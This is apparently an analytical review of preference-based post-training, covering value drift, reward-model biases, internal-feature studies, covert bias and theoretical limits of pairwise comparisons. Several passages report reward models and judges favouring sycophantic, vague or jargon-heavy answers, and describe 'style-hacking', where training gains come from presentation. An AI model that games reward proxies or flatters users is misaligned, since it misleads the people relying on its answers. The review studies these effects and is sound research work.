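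Relationship-seeking may therefore be a side effect. It differs from informality, so settling the question would require scoring the original pairs for relationship-seeking itself. The "other models" also appear to include the prompted versions, so the comparison isn't a clean before-and-after one. The prompted versions gave shorter first answers (262 characters on average, against 306 for the original model and 355 for the tuned ones). Longer answers tended to score higher on all three traits that grew, so some of the difference may be due to length.

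### Stances on contested questions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked when models acquire values during supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They first fine-tuned four pretrained models (Llama 3 at 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 at 4 and 8 billion) on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions. They then ran PPO, DPO or SimPO on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF.

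Their test has 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", with 50 on each of 11 topics. The model answered each question five times at each saved stage of training. GPT-4o then estimated the probabilities that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The model's stance on a topic is the average of these probabilities, and *drift* is the change in that average between two stages.

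Supervised fine-tuning changed stances early in training, sometimes by a large amount. On immigration, training the small Llama model on WildChat raised the neutral share by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first 9% of steps. Training it on Alpaca did not change the neutral share but raised support by 0.15. Neither dataset is mainly meant to teach values.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training then causes "minimal to no" drift. Their results for UltraFeedback, measured as the change in the probability of a supportive answer, are less clear-cut.

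| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

SimPO moved support for immigration slightly more than supervised training on Alpaca did. Preference training usually seems to move stances less than training on WildChat did, but how much it moves them depends on the method and the topic.

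They attribute the small drifts to a small *value gap*. The chosen and rejected answers in these datasets tend to take the same stance and differ in style or tone, so the pairs contain little preference between stances. If they are right, the models didn't fail to learn anything, and SimPO's +0.27 on climate change is a side effect.

To test the explanation, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write 9,453 pairs of answers, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the dataset always labeled the supporting answer as chosen, and the other reversed the labels. The results below are for the small Llama model on immigration, after supervised training on WildChat.

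- *PPO* left support unchanged when the labels favoured it, and lowered it by only 0.02 when they didn't.
- *DPO* raised support by 0.53 when the labels favoured it. With reversed labels the model moved towards opposition but didn't adopt it as its main stance. (The paper gives a drift of 0.46 for this case and labels it as support, apparently by mistake.)
- *SimPO* raised support by 0.15.

PPO's result fully counts as an unlearned preference because every label favoured one stance and the model's behaviour didn't shift to match. The cause seems to be the penalty for moving away from the reference model, since lowering the penalty's weight, beta, allowed larger drifts. A developer could therefore get a different result from the same algorithm and data by changing beta.

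The value gap explains DPO's behaviour well, but not PPO's or SimPO's. On immigration, PPO and SimPO both moved support more with UltraFeedback (+0.11 and +0.18) than with pairs of responses that disagreed outright (0.00 and +0.15). This may be because the datasets also differ in size and subject.

Bhatia and colleagues also suggest that DPO's signal is strongest when the starting model already favours the preferred stance. But DPO gives every preference pair the same weight at the start of training, so the arithmetic of odds may be a better explanation. Suppose training multiplies the odds of the chosen stance by 10. A stance that starts at 40% rises to 87%, while one that starts at 5% reaches only 34%. The same change in odds makes the first stance dominant in what the model writes but leaves the second in the minority.

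### Surface features in place of quality

A model can also learn a stand-in for the preference that labelers had in mind. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined five possible stand-ins: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate it, then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both versions would share any other effects of rewriting. Three people compared each pair.

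They report *skew*, which is how often a model prefers the exaggerated version, and *miscalibration*, which is how often its choice differs from that of the majority of the three people. They tested four reward models trained on the Skywork preference dataset and three general models acting as judges.

Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The reward models disagreed with it more than 50% of the time on vagueness and jargon. The judge models preferred the sycophantic version in about 75–85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half.

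A model can have high skew and still match people's preferences. The models preferred lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred them about as often, and lists had the lowest miscalibration of the five features. The 39.4% miscalibration rate also needs a baseline. If 60% of people prefer one answer, a majority of three people will pick the other 35% of the time, so even a model that always sides with the larger group would look badly miscalibrated on close pairs. The gap between the models' skew and people's is less sensitive to this noise, and it averaged 20.5 points for the reward models.

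Some of the bias can be traced to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer used lists, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Even this slight preference can produce a large skew, because skew counts how often one version scores higher, regardless of the margin. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 54.4% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.18. A reward model that has learned exactly this difference will prefer the jargon version every time two answers differ only in jargon. In RLHF with a beta of 0.1, the same difference multiplies the odds of the jargon version over the plain one by about six.

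A reward model can accurately reproduce the statistics of its data and still lead a language model to develop a habit that people dislike. In the controlled pairs, the five features correlated weakly and negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

To reduce these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers in which neither had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap in skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on the original RewardBench hardly changed. The results improved most for vagueness and jargon. Miscalibration rose for lists (12.6% to 17.3%) and sycophancy (40.6% to 44.4%), where the reward models had not been more biased than people before this training. Developers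 therefore need to measure what people prefer before they train a reward model against a feature.

### Looking for the preference inside the model

Behavioural tests find only the traits that researchers think to test. Some researchers have instead tried to find out what a model learned by examining its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and trained a small adapter on UltraFeedback with the SimPO loss. The adapter could change a model only by turning features of a sparse autoencoder up or down at one layer. Many of these features have written descriptions, so the researchers could sort them into kinds. "Style" features concern punctuation, lists and the like, while "alignment" features concern concepts such as honesty and safety.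 The researchers then switched off the adapter's changes to one kind at a time and measured how much the loss rose.

| Model | Loss before training | With adapter | Style changes off | Alignment changes off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.99 | 2.58 | 5.12 | 2.63 | 5.45 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.09 | 2.46 | 3.21 | 2.67 | 4.10 |

In the small model, switching off the style changes undid 58% of the improvement in loss, while switching off the alignment changes undid 1%. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking". The term fits the larger model less well, because style changes accounted for only 21% of its improvement and alignment changes for 6%. More than half of the improvement remained with both switched off, so most of it came from features related to neither style nor alignment.

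Ordinary fine-tuning probably doesn't work the same way. The adapter lowered the loss but severely degraded the models' writing. The 9B model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Its score on school mathematics fell from 76% to zero, whereas a fully fine-tuned 9B model scored 78%. The two forms of training evidently lowered the loss in different ways. The experiment still shows that a model can satisfy much of this preference objective through presentation, which is consistent with the formatting preferences that Movva and colleagues found in the labels.

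*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues) examines more directly whether a model's internal representation of good and bad matches the feedback it received. The paper defines a *learned feedback pattern* as a change in activations, caused by fine-tuning, that improves performance on the fine-tuning task.

In one of their tasks, the true preference is fully known because the reward is the sum of published sentiment ratings for individual words. They used PPO with this reward to train small models to continue film reviews, then trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers that had changed most. They compared the activations for sets of three near-identical sentences, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful", and took the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" as the model's implicit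 reward for "great". They then trained a *probe*, a simple regression, to predict these distances from the activations. The researchers can check the probe's estimates for other words against the published ratings. If "precious" has a positive rating but the probe's estimate is negative, the model has diverged from its feedback on that word.

This could detect a preference that a model has absorbed but rarely expresses, which counting its outputs would miss. But the researchers mark the distance as positive or negative based on which sentence they wrote as the good one, so the probe partly learns their labels. And a pretrained model can already tell praise from complaint, so a match with the ratings is evidence of learning only if the same probe does worse on the model before fine-tuning.

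### Can preference training teach two traits at once?

*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) seems to show that preference training can't pass on a class of traits. Mahesh wanted a model to describe people in various jobs with both an "agentic" word, such as *confident*, and a "communal" word, such as *caring*. Mahesh prompted the model for a short sentence beginning, for example, "The nurse was", without mentioning this requirement. A sentence passed if it contained at least one word from each of two ten-word lists.

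Mahesh found that 99.87% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's outputs passed after supervised fine-tuning on 750 example sentences, compared with 4.51% after DPO on 750 pairs. He concludes that pairwise preferences can rank answers but can't express a requirement for both A *and* B, and that this limit applies to RLHF and every other pairwise method.

The two training sets taught different things. Mahesh generated the supervised examples from 18 templates, such as "Known for being [agentic] yet [communal], the [occupation] excelled", and filled the slots from the same word lists that the test checks, so a model that copies the templates passes almost automatically. In the DPO pairs, the chosen sentence had both agentic and communal words, and the rejected one was "unbalanced". In his example, the rejected text contains "ambitious" and "bold" but no communal word.

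If the other pairs are like this one, none of them compares a balanced sentence with a sentence that has neither kind of word. Training on them would then not directly discourage sentences with neither kind, just as training on a dataset of equally polite answers would not encourage politeness. Such sentences made up 66% of the DPO model's outputs.

Mahesh reads the 66% as a sign that DPO taught the model to avoid trait words. He gives no figure for the same model before training, but his results for three other untuned models suggest the opposite. Between 80% and 87% of their sentences had neither kind of word, and almost none had both. If the 8B model started out similarly, DPO made sentences with either trait alone, and sentences with both, more common. The model may even have learned to rank balanced sentences above unbalanced ones in most pairs. Measuring its reward accuracy would test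 this.

The general conclusion doesn't follow from the mathematics either. A reward can be 1 for balanced sentences, which have both traits, and 0 for all others, and the Bradley-Terry model can represent that reward. Suppose the reference model writes balanced sentences 0.1% of the time and beta is 0.1, as in the experiment. The model that maximizes the RLHF objective multiplies their odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and so writes them 96% of the time. A reward difference of 1 requires only that 73% of labelers prefer the balanced sentence. The argument is weakest for KTO, one of the methods to which Mahesh extends his claim, because KTO doesn't use pairs.

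The experiment supports a narrower claim that when a model almost never produces the wanted behaviour, a few hundred preference pairs and about 140 updates may do little, while the same number of direct examples can be enough. The supervised run also used a learning rate four times that of the DPO run. A fairer test would add rejected sentences with neither trait, tune the learning rate for each method and report results from before training. It could also run DPO after a short round of supervised training, as developers usually do.

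### Overt and covert racial bias

Some biases appear when a prompt names a racial group, and others, called covert biases, appear only when the model has to infer the group from how someone writes. *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether preference training changes both kinds. It followed up work by Hofmann and colleagues, who had found the strongest covert biases in models trained with human feedback.

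The covert test uses tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in Standard American English. The model reads a prompt such as "He says '…'. He is", and the researchers record the probability of a trait word like *brilliant* coming next. The association score of trait $t$ is

$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{p(t \mid x_i)}{p(t \mid y_i)},$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt with a tweet in African American English and $y_i$ is the same prompt with its Standard American English version. The score is positive if the model links the trait more with African American English, and an unbiased model would score zero on every trait. Another covert test uses unrelated tweets in the two dialects. The overt test puts words such as "Black" and "White" in place of the tweets.

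One study trained Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF with DPO and ORPO, two related methods that use no reward model, and with RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning. Before training, the model associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standard American English. This pattern remained after training with each of the three methods, while the model's overt associations changed more.

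In the published figures for DPO, the average covert score on the matched tweets rose by 0.175, with a standard deviation of only 0.031, so nearly every trait shifted by about the same amount and the pattern across traits remained. In the overt test, the standard deviation was 0.232, so some traits shifted much more than others. The contrast is weaker for the unrelated tweets, where the covert scores varied almost as much as the overt ones, with a standard deviation of 0.201.

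Barnhart and colleagues give stronger support for the claim that training leaves covert bias in place than for the claim that it removes overt bias. They describe the overt biases as "more malleable", which means easier to change in either direction. In the overt setting, the traits that each model they compared linked most strongly with African Americans were still unfavourable on average.

Supervised fine-tuning made the associations harder to shift. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on 100,000 instruction examples before DPO shrank the average change on matched tweets from 0.175 to 0.053, and the overt change from −0.365 to −0.032. Bhatia and colleagues similarly found that supervised training on WildChat did more to set stances than the preference training that followed.

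Barnhart and colleagues take their results as evidence that current alignment methods are inadequate for subtle goals such as reducing covert bias. But the results may reflect the data more than the methods, since few pairs in HH-RLHF are likely to differ in how the answer treats a speaker's dialect. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate about 75,000 of the pairs into African American English and trained on those. The covert associations shifted, but their overall pattern persisted. Since the translated dataset was entirely in one dialect, dialect couldn't distinguish the chosen answers from the rejected ones. To teach equal treatment, the pairs would need a chosen answer that treats the speaker like anyone else and a rejected answer that doesn't.

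## Which preferences cannot be learned from pairwise comparisons?

If 60% of raters slightly prefer answer A and 40% strongly prefer answer B, a tally of their choices shows only that A wins 60% of the time. Raters may like B more on average, but training on the tally cannot reveal this, whatever the loss function or model size.

Pairwise comparisons cannot reveal a preference if two groups of people who want different things would make the same comparisons, because no method can work out from the comparisons which group it is serving. If no such groups exist, the failure to learn the preference comes from training, and a better method could succeed.

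### When the objective is at fault

Near-identical answers can cause a failure that has nothing to do with the data. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) proves that a neural network can come close to the lowest loss it can reach and still rank a pair wrongly. Suppose two answers are so similar that the network scores them within 0.001 of each other whatever its weights, and every rater prefers the first. The lowest loss the network can reach on this pair is 0.6926. If it wrongly scores the second answer 0.001 higher, its loss is 0.6936, an increase of only 0.001.

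The guarantee described earlier, which links loss to accuracy, still holds. It depends on the gap between the network's loss and the lowest loss any predictor can achieve. Here the lowest loss is zero and the network's is 0.69, a gap too large for the guarantee to rule out any level of accuracy.

The raters in this example all make the same choices, so the remedy is to change the objective. Mohri and Zhong prove that requiring a minimum margin restores the guarantee. Their method scales the margin to the difference in meaning between the answers, so the required margin is smallest for near-synonyms, where users would hardly notice a wrong ranking.

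### Circular preferences

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Any ranking of the three answers gets at least one of these pairs wrong. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent the cycle. If every pair comes up equally often, the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, and the model then predicts 50% for every pair.

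That model matches 50% of the votes if ties get half credit. The ranking A, B, C would match 57%, and a predictor that treats each pair separately would match 70%. The scores with the lowest loss are therefore less accurate than that ranking.

Preferences can also break the Bradley-Terry model without being circular. In the last two columns of this table, the raters' preferences follow the order A, B, C, but they prefer A to C only 70% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model that fits the other two pairs would predict 84%.

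| Pair | Circular: raters | Circular: best fit | Ordered: raters | Ordered: best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 50% | 70% | 64% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% | 70% | 64% |
| A over C | 30% | 50% | 70% | 76% |

In the ordered case the fit gets the percentages wrong but all three rankings right.

Cycles can arise even if every rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 67% of raters. Consistent raters can't produce a stronger cycle, because each ranking agrees with at most two of the three results. A cycle in which every win is by 70% of raters needs some raters whose own preferences are circular, perhaps because they judge one pair on accuracy and another on tone.

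### Triangle-curl

Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model. Let $f^*(y, y')$ be the log-odds that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$. For three answers to the same prompt, they add the log-odds around the triangle:

$$\mathrm{curl} = f^*(y_1,y_2) + f^*(y_2,y_3) + f^*(y_3,y_1).$$

If each log-odds is a difference of two scores, the three log-odds around a triple sum to zero, because every score is added once and subtracted once. A 70% preference has log-odds of 0.85, so the sum is 2.54 in the circular case and 0.85 in the ordered one. *Triangle-curl*, written $\mathcal{I}(f^*)$, is the average of the squared sum over randomly drawn triples of answers. It is zero exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model.

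They then bound the loss that any set of scores must incur beyond the lowest possible loss $\mathcal{L}^*$:

$$\inf_{s}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Delta_s) - \mathcal{L}^*\big) \;\le\; \tfrac18\,\inf_{s}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_s - \Delta_{s^*})^2\big] + \tfrac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}(f^*).$$

Here $\Delta_s$ is the difference between two answers' scores, and $s^*$ scores each answer by its average log-odds against a randomly drawn one. The first term reflects how well the network can approximate those scores, and a larger network can shrink it towards zero. The second term depends only on people's preferences, so the limit it sets differs from misspecification caused by a restricted model.

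In the circular case, if the three answers are equally likely and draws can repeat, triangle-curl is 1.44. The upper bound on excess loss is then 0.060, and the actual excess loss is 0.055. When all preferences and predictions lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the excess loss is also at least $\delta^2\mathcal{I}(f^*)/6$, which is about 0.02 here with $\delta$ just under 0.3.

Excess loss doesn't count wrong rankings, as the ordered case shows. The theory also excludes unanimous preferences, because their log-odds are infinite. A dataset with two answers per prompt contains no triangles, so nobody can compute triangle-curl from it. Even with three answers per prompt, each pair would need many votes. Wills and colleagues leave a practical estimator to future work, so it is still an open question how circular people's preferences about chatbot answers are.

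A cycle is visible in the comparisons, unlike the 60–40 disagreement. A model that reads both answers together, like NVIDIA's reward model for Nemotron 3 Ultra, can in principle predict 70% for all three pairs. DPO cannot, because it gives each answer its own score.

### Raters who want different things

Return to the raters who disagree about A and B, and compare two populations that differ only in how much the minority cares.

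| | Strong minority | Mild minority |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | prefer A by 1 | prefer A by 1 |
| 40% of raters | prefer B by 5 | prefer B by 0.1 |
| Better on average | B, by 1.4 | A, by 0.56 |
| Votes for A if raters always pick their favourite | 60% | 60% |
| Votes for A if raters follow Bradley-Terry | 44% | 63% |

If raters always pick their favourite, the two populations produce identical data even though the right answer differs between them. With Bradley-Terry raters, who sometimes choose against their own preference, the vote shares differ and happen to indicate the right answer in both cases.

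The majority can favor the option that is worse on average. Suppose the 60% prefer A by 2 and the 40% still prefer B by 5. A gets 53% of the votes, although B is better by 0.8 on average. A would also get 53% if everyone preferred it by 0.125.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, including the rater's identity and instructions. In HH-RLHF, some raters compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and a model trained on the combined data isn't given the instruction that applied to each comparison.

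They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. The theorem assumes that each pair is equally likely to come up. With two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote, so A wins with either minority when raters always pick their favourite.

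Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This helps the majority slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to pay for college.

### The impossibility result

The example with the strong and mild minorities is essentially the impossibility result that Siththaranjan and colleagues proved for two answers, two types of rater and raters who always pick their favourite. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to any rule in which the chance of choosing an answer varies continuously with the difference in reward. With at least two answers and two types of rater, no method can learn the ranking by average reward from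 anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

They also give a reason for choosing the average as the target. Comparisons can't determine the absolute level of a rater's rewards, and some ways of combining raters' rewards depend on that level. Suppose one rater gives A and B rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 5. A developer who wants to maximize the reward of the worst-off rater would consider A and B tied, because the lowest reward for each is 0. Adding 10 to both of the first rater's rewards changes none of that rater's choices, but B now wins, because its lowest reward is 5 while A's is still 0. The same change raises the average reward of both answers by 5, so their ranking by average stays the same.

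The average is also flawed, because the Bradley-Terry model measures how strong a preference is by how consistently the rater chooses. Preferring B by 5 means picking B 99.3% of the time. A rater with a mild preference who judges very carefully would look the same as one with a strong preference.

### When the choice of comparisons decides the winner

The Borda count of an answer also depends on which other answers it is compared with. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of rater.

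| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Answer 2 is best on average. If answers 1 and 2 are sampled equally often, DPO ranks answer 2 first when answer 3 makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but ranks answer 1 first when answer 3 makes up 4%. Answer 3 is the worst on average, but answer 1 beats it more often than answer 2 does, so more comparisons with answer 3 favor answer 1.

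A compromise can win in the same way, even if no rater strongly prefers it. In another example from the same paper, a third of raters strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries tie for the best average reward, but a medium one beats either in 50.3% of comparisons.

To see how often this matters, they estimated rewards from different political groups' answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option came up for comparison could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. The 20% is only a rough guide to preference datasets, because survey options aren't chatbot answers and the estimates depend on an assumed model of choice.

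### What information about raters restores

Having each rater compare A and B twice distinguishes the two populations that both gave A 53% of the votes. Raters pick A both times in 47% of cases when 60% of them prefer A and 40% prefer B, but in only 28% of cases when everyone prefers A by 0.125.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many votes each rater must give to rank answers when raters differ. Let $p$ be a rater's chance of picking answer A over answer B. With $d$ votes per rater, the chance of any pattern of votes is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $d$, so the votes determine only the population averages of $p, p^2, \ldots, p^d$. The rater's difference in utility between the two answers is proportional to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which isn't a polynomial. Two populations can therefore match on all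 $d$ averages and still disagree about which answer is better.

However, if differences in utility are bounded, a polynomial can approximate that logarithm closely, with an error that shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. The number of votes needed per rater then grows only as $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average utility to be detected, so halving the gap adds a fixed number of votes per rater. The number of raters needed still grows roughly as $1/\Delta^2$.

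One of their methods estimates a rater's difference in utility from $w$ wins for A in $d$ votes as

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\big(H_w - H_{d-w}\big), \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \cdots + \tfrac1k,$$

with $H_0 = 0$. Here $\beta$ sets how consistently raters choose, and isn't the beta of DPO. If $\beta$ is 1 and the true difference is 1, the estimate averages 0.46 with one vote, 0.82 with three and 0.93 with five. Each estimate is noisy, but averaging over many raters removes the noise and leaves only this small bias.

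Existing data rarely allow this. Aiyer and Shao note that one LMArena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The theory also requires repeated votes on the same pair to be independent, but people tend to remember what they chose.

Shirali and colleagues ask for less. If the data link two comparisons made by the same person, which needn't involve the same answers, a model can estimate how much raters' reward differences vary. They use that variance to correct DPO's prediction of the vote share:

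$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta r)] \approx \sigma(\overline{\Delta r}) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\overline{\Delta r})\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta r),$$

where $\Delta r$ is one rater's difference in reward and $\overline{\Delta r}$ the average. In a small simulation with three types of rater, the correction moved DPO's favourite answers from the compromise to those with the best average reward.

The correction is less reliable when raters disagree strongly. If 60% of raters prefer A by 2 and 40% prefer B by 5, the average difference is −0.8 and the variance is 11.8. DPO's formula predicts that A gets 31% of the votes, and the corrected formula predicts 79%. The true share is 53%, so the correction overshoots by 26 percentage points.

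Recovering the average preference exactly with a DPO-style loss requires a label from every type of rater on every pair. The loss that Shirali and colleagues propose uses only the pairs on which all types agree. If one type prefers A by 2 and an equally common type prefers B by 5, the odds that an agreed choice is A are $e^{2} \times e^{-5} = e^{-3}$. The exponent is the sum of the two types' preferences for A, so halving it gives the average, −1.5. But the two types would agree only 12% of the time, so the loss would discard 88% of the labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss of this kind has to discard the pairs on which types disagree.

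In a test on Llama-3-8B with simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length text, the loss raised agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7% for the tuned language model and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model. But the simulation redrew the three raters' choices on each pair until all three agreed, so it did not account for the data lost when labels are discarded. Developers who know each rater's type can avoid discarding labels by training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

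### Missing strength of preference

Pairwise comparisons can fail to reveal the better option even when they come from a single rater who never makes mistakes. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) treats a pretrained model as a set of strategies for answering questions, and post-training as only choosing which strategy to use for which question. The model can't recognize every kind of question in advance, so it has to use one strategy for many questions whose best strategies differ.

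That makes the problem resemble an election, with strategies as candidates and questions as voters. Suppose a model can't tell eight easy questions from two hard ones and must choose between answering directly and checking its work. The table gives two possible sets of values for the answers.

| Questions | Winner | Case 1: direct, careful | Case 2: direct, careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 easy | direct | 1.0, 0.9 | 1.0, 0.2 |
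| 2 hard | careful | 0.0, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.9 |
| Average | | 0.80, **0.90** | **0.96**, 0.34 |

Direct answers win eight of the ten comparisons in both cases, but careful answers are better overall in the first. Even an unlimited number of error-free comparisons cannot distinguish the two cases. If the model could tell easy questions from hard ones, the comparisons would be enough, because it could give whichever type of answer wins for each kind of question.

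Voting theorists measure this loss by *distortion*, the value of the best available choice divided by the value of the choice made. A method that picks direct answers in the first case has a distortion of 0.90/0.80, or about 1.1. Distortion can be far higher. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any training method, some set of values makes the distortion at least proportional to the square root of the number of strategies, even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons during training.

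A simplified version of the argument uses 100 strategies and ten equally large groups of questions, each with a different favourite strategy. In one group, the favourite is worth 1 and every other strategy 0. In the other nine, every strategy is worth almost exactly 0.01. Using the first group's favourite everywhere gives an average value of 0.109. But the rankings don't show which group has the favourite worth 1, and any method must give at least one of the ten favourites a probability of 10% or less. If that favourite is the one worth 1, the expected value is at most 0.019, for a distortion of nearly 6.

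Noisy choices can reveal how strongly raters prefer one option to another, as they do when raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), if raters share the same utilities and there are many comparisons, a Bradley-Terry fit would recover those utilities up to a constant and bring the distortion down to 1, its ideal value. When raters' utilities differ, each comparison comes from a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, so the fit no longer recovers the utilities and no method can avoid some distortion.

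Zhao and colleagues add that nobody can verify that raters' noise follows the required formula. If the chance of choosing an answer is proportional to its value, rather than to the exponential of its value, then answers worth 0.9 and 0.3 produce the same 75–25 split as answers worth 0.003 and 0.001. We can then infer the ratio of the two values from the split, but not how far apart they are. Under that rule, the worst-case distortion grows in proportion to the number of strategies.

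These worst cases don't establish how much value ordinary preference training loses. More direct evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who took 50 reasoning and mathematics questions and selected two correct answers to each, one of which included backtracking to check or revise the reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, chose the answer without backtracking in a clear majority of cases. But backtracking is useful because it sometimes corrects a wrong answer, and a test that uses only correct answers leaves out the comparisons in which it would be preferred for that reason.

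### What training recovers when the Bradley-Terry model fails

A Bradley-Terry model can still be useful on data that don't fit it. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training on such data finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to the true preferences, giving more weight to pairs that come up more often. The 64%, 64% and 76% in the ordered example are such an approximation.

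A test of this used 16 artificial items whose true scores were known. The preferences were changed so that no scores could reproduce them, but the closest approximation stayed the same. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were about as close to that approximation as they were with ordinary Bradley-Terry data. The predicted preferences were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points on the ordinary data.

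The closest approximation can get even a consistent order wrong. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. A wins a majority against each of the others, but B has the higher average win rate (Borda count), at 74% to A's 51%. If the pairs come up equally often, training therefore puts B first.

Pukdee and colleagues also give a way to judge in advance whether the model will fit. The model fits if the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are drawn independently, for example from a good generator and a bad one. Each answer's score is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the good generator to its probability under the bad one. Pairs made by editing one answer into the other, like the corrected mathematics answers that Lin and Han used, break this condition. This is a warning sign, but the model may still fit. If each answer appears in just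 one pair, some set of scores fits any win rates, because there are no triangles of comparisons that could be inconsistent.

When the Bradley-Terry model holds, whether training ranks a pair correctly depends largely on the *margin*, the true difference in score. If the error in the estimated difference is smaller than the margin, the ranking is correct. A margin of 0.125 means 53% of raters prefer the better answer, and it would take about 1,000 votes on that pair alone to distinguish this from a tie. At a margin of 0.02, it would take about 38,000. Training can use fewer votes per pair because it also learns from similar pairs.

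To isolate the effect, Pukdee and colleagues replaced the true scores of the 16 items with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which raised the smallest margin to 0.125. Networks trained on the new scores ranked pairs more accurately, especially the pairs that had been closest together, but the advantage shrank as the researchers added data. Preferences with small margins can therefore be learned, but they take more data. Developers can't apply this method directly, because spacing out the scores means changing how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

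The comparisons also have to connect the answers. If raters compare A only with B, and C only with D, the votes alone can't determine whether A is better than C. Pukdee and colleagues defined a measure of this connectivity and computed it for reward models trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested the models on UltraFeedback pairs that another reward model had relabeled.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
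|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The Stanford data did better than the two safety datasets despite smaller margins, which fits the theory. But four datasets are weak evidence, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because it matched the test.

### Which limits disappear with other feedback?

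| Limit | What removes or reduces it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Circular preferences | a model that reads both answers together | no single best answer |
| Differences among raters | repeated votes from each rater, or labels from every type | people remember earlier votes; many more labels |
| Missing strength of preference | some numerical scores | scores must mean the same thing across raters |
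| Small margins | more votes | cost |

For a circular preference, a sensible target is a mixture of answers. In the 70% cycle, a model that gives A, B and C equally often is preferred exactly half the time against any one of them. Any other mixture is preferred less than half the time against at least one of them.

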